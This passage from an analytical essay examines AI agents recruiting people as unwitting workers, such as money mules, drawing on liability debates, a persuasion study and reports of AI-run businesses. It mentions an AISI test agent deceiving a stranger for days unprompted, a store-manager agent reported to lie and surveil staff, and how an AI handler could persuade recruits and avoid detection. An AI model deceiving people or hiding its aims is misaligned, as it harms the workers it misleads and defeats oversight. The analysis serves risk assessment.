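If a fraudster tells an AI agent to recruit money mules, the fraudster is the hidden employer and the AI agent is only the handler. If the agent instead used workers to serve an aim nobody had given it, and hid this from them, the agent would itself be the hidden employer. AISI's case lies between these, because AISI set the goal of solving the challenge but had not asked the agent to deceive a stranger to reach it.

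Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that when an AI agent hires a person to carry out a crime, nobody could be left responsible for it. In the laudanum case, the judges could treat the poisoning as the mother's own act. An AI agent has no legal personality and can't have a guilty mind in law. If its user had asked for something legal and the worker was deceived, the court may have nobody to hold responsible in the way it did the mother.

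Krook proposes holding users and workers liable for commonly known risks even if they intended no crime, and punishing people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. The first proposal seems fairer to users than to workers, because a user can choose how much freedom to give an AI agent, while a worker who sees only one small errand has little chance of learning its purpose.

### How persuasive AI systems are

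A handler has to make the story believable, and AI systems seem to be good at that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations in which participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

In the first three of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more than those who had a neutral chat, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more.

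The AI's advantage came largely from its speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and reply length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were bad at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

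An AI agent could help a hidden employer when a recruit starts asking questions. Adam, the British money mule, kept going after a single vague answer about where the money came from. If a recruit asked more than he did, an AI agent could immediately give a detailed answer to each question.

But recruiting someone is different from changing their view on a policy or getting them to give away a few pence. The participants had volunteered for a paid study and talked to a stranger for 10 to 14 minutes, without risking their bank accounts or a criminal record. The AI's effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Reshipping gangs, though, needed their mules to believe the story for only about 30 days, and the study didn't measure how much of the effect remained after a month.

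Better persuasion may not matter much for ordinary fake jobs, because scammers already find recruits by sending the same message to thousands of people. Better persuasion would matter more when a plan depends on one particular person. The maintainer was such a person, and refused despite pressure from several invented people.

### Talking to everyone at once

Your Mule Cashout hired about 41 people a week. If each hire took ten one-hour conversations, the group would have needed 410 hours of recruiting a week, the work of roughly ten full-time staff. An AI agent could hold all those conversations at once without losing patience. If mules are the bottleneck in bank fraud, as Florêncio and Herley think, cheaper recruitment could lead to more theft.

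The criminals might gain more from not having ten recruiters who know about the fraud. An AI handler doesn't need a share of the proceeds and can't be tempted by a reduced sentence. But it could refuse the work or, like the AI agents in AISI's test, do something its operators didn't want.

AI agents can also check on workers at almost no cost. Reece Rogers, a journalist at WIRED, accepted a $110 job on RentAHuman delivering flowers to Anthropic, then learned that it was a marketing stunt for an AI start-up and decided not to go. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka insanları kiralayıp çalıştırdı! İşçiler kabusu yaşadı* reports that the AI agent sent him ten messages, one every half hour, asking whether he had delivered the flowers. He had no reason to fear the sender, and he still didn't go.

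Contacting more people also makes it more likely that somebody will raise the alarm. Suppose each person whom an AI agent approaches has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of people approached. For 100 people that is 63%, and for 1,000 it is almost 100%.

How much a report matters depends on what it reveals. A complaint about one of Your Mule Cashout's mules led mostly to a fake company. The sort of AI Yudkowsky describes would have much more to lose if the first report led someone to look at what it was doing.

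### No handler to arrest

Police can't arrest an AI agent, question it in custody or stop it at a border. A recruit whose handler was an AI agent could give them only account names, messages and payment details.

Krook notes that an AI agent hiring through the usual websites needs someone to supply a credit card or a login. Those could still lead police to a person. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the company may also have records of everything it wrote, which police rarely have for a human handler. An AI agent is also much easier to stop than a fugitive in another country, if whoever controls the computers wants to stop it. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the security alert, but a criminal running a model on his own machines would have no reason to do so.

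A handler whom the recruit never sees is also easy to impersonate. A recruit who knows an AI agent only through text would have as much trouble checking who was writing as Jonathan Toebbe did.

### Money, checks and competence

The testers gave GPT-4 its $250, but an AI agent may not need money to recruit people, since Your Mule Cashout's recruits reportedly worked for nothing. An agent could also promise wages and not pay them, though it would still need email addresses, job advertisements and profiles that looked real.

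Websites can make it harder for AI agents to keep profiles. The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company in which AI agents held most of the jobs, including that of co-chief executive. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that LinkedIn quickly banned all the agents' profiles except the co-chief executive's, which it banned later, after the profile had gained more than 300 connections.

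Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on the jobs at RentAHuman. The rules flagged 52 jobs, and the researchers considered 51 of them abusive. That success rate is probably too high, because they wrote the rules after studying the same jobs. But the site apparently had no such screening, so even much less accurate rules would have been an improvement.

AI agents have also been poor managers. Ratliff's agents forgot about tasks they had given a human intern, and one sent her 11 messages in a minute. Another dismissed her by voicemail, then wrote to her as though she still worked there. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, mentions that Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan for the San Francisco shop.

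Luna was also slow to recommend firing a worker. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna issued warnings and arranged training for months, and that staff at Andon Labs had to remind it of its own rules before it recommended dismissal. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

Future AI agents may be less forgetful, and it would be unwise to rely on Luna's successors being as lenient. Agents have improved quickly since 2023, when a researcher had to type for GPT-4. In AISI's test, one pursued a complicated deception for days without anyone suggesting it.

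Even a very capable AI agent would depend on what its workers told it about the world. In the lobster case, people had to describe photographs and videos to the AI agent. The parcel fires showed that somebody has to follow a divided operation from end to end. An AI agent could follow every courier at once, but only if the couriers noticed what mattered and reported it honestly.

Skilled work is also harder to get from people who don't know its purpose. Someone can deliver a parcel without knowing what is in it, but a chemist or an engineer usually needs to know what a job is for to do it properly, and may recognise a dangerous request. An AI could avoid this by breaking skilled work into errands that anyone can do, but it would have to foresee nearly everything that might go wrong, because workers who don't know the purpose can't tell which mistakes are serious. Yudkowsky assumes an AI intelligent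 enough to do this, but the AI agents that have hired people so far have needed human help with much simpler jobs.
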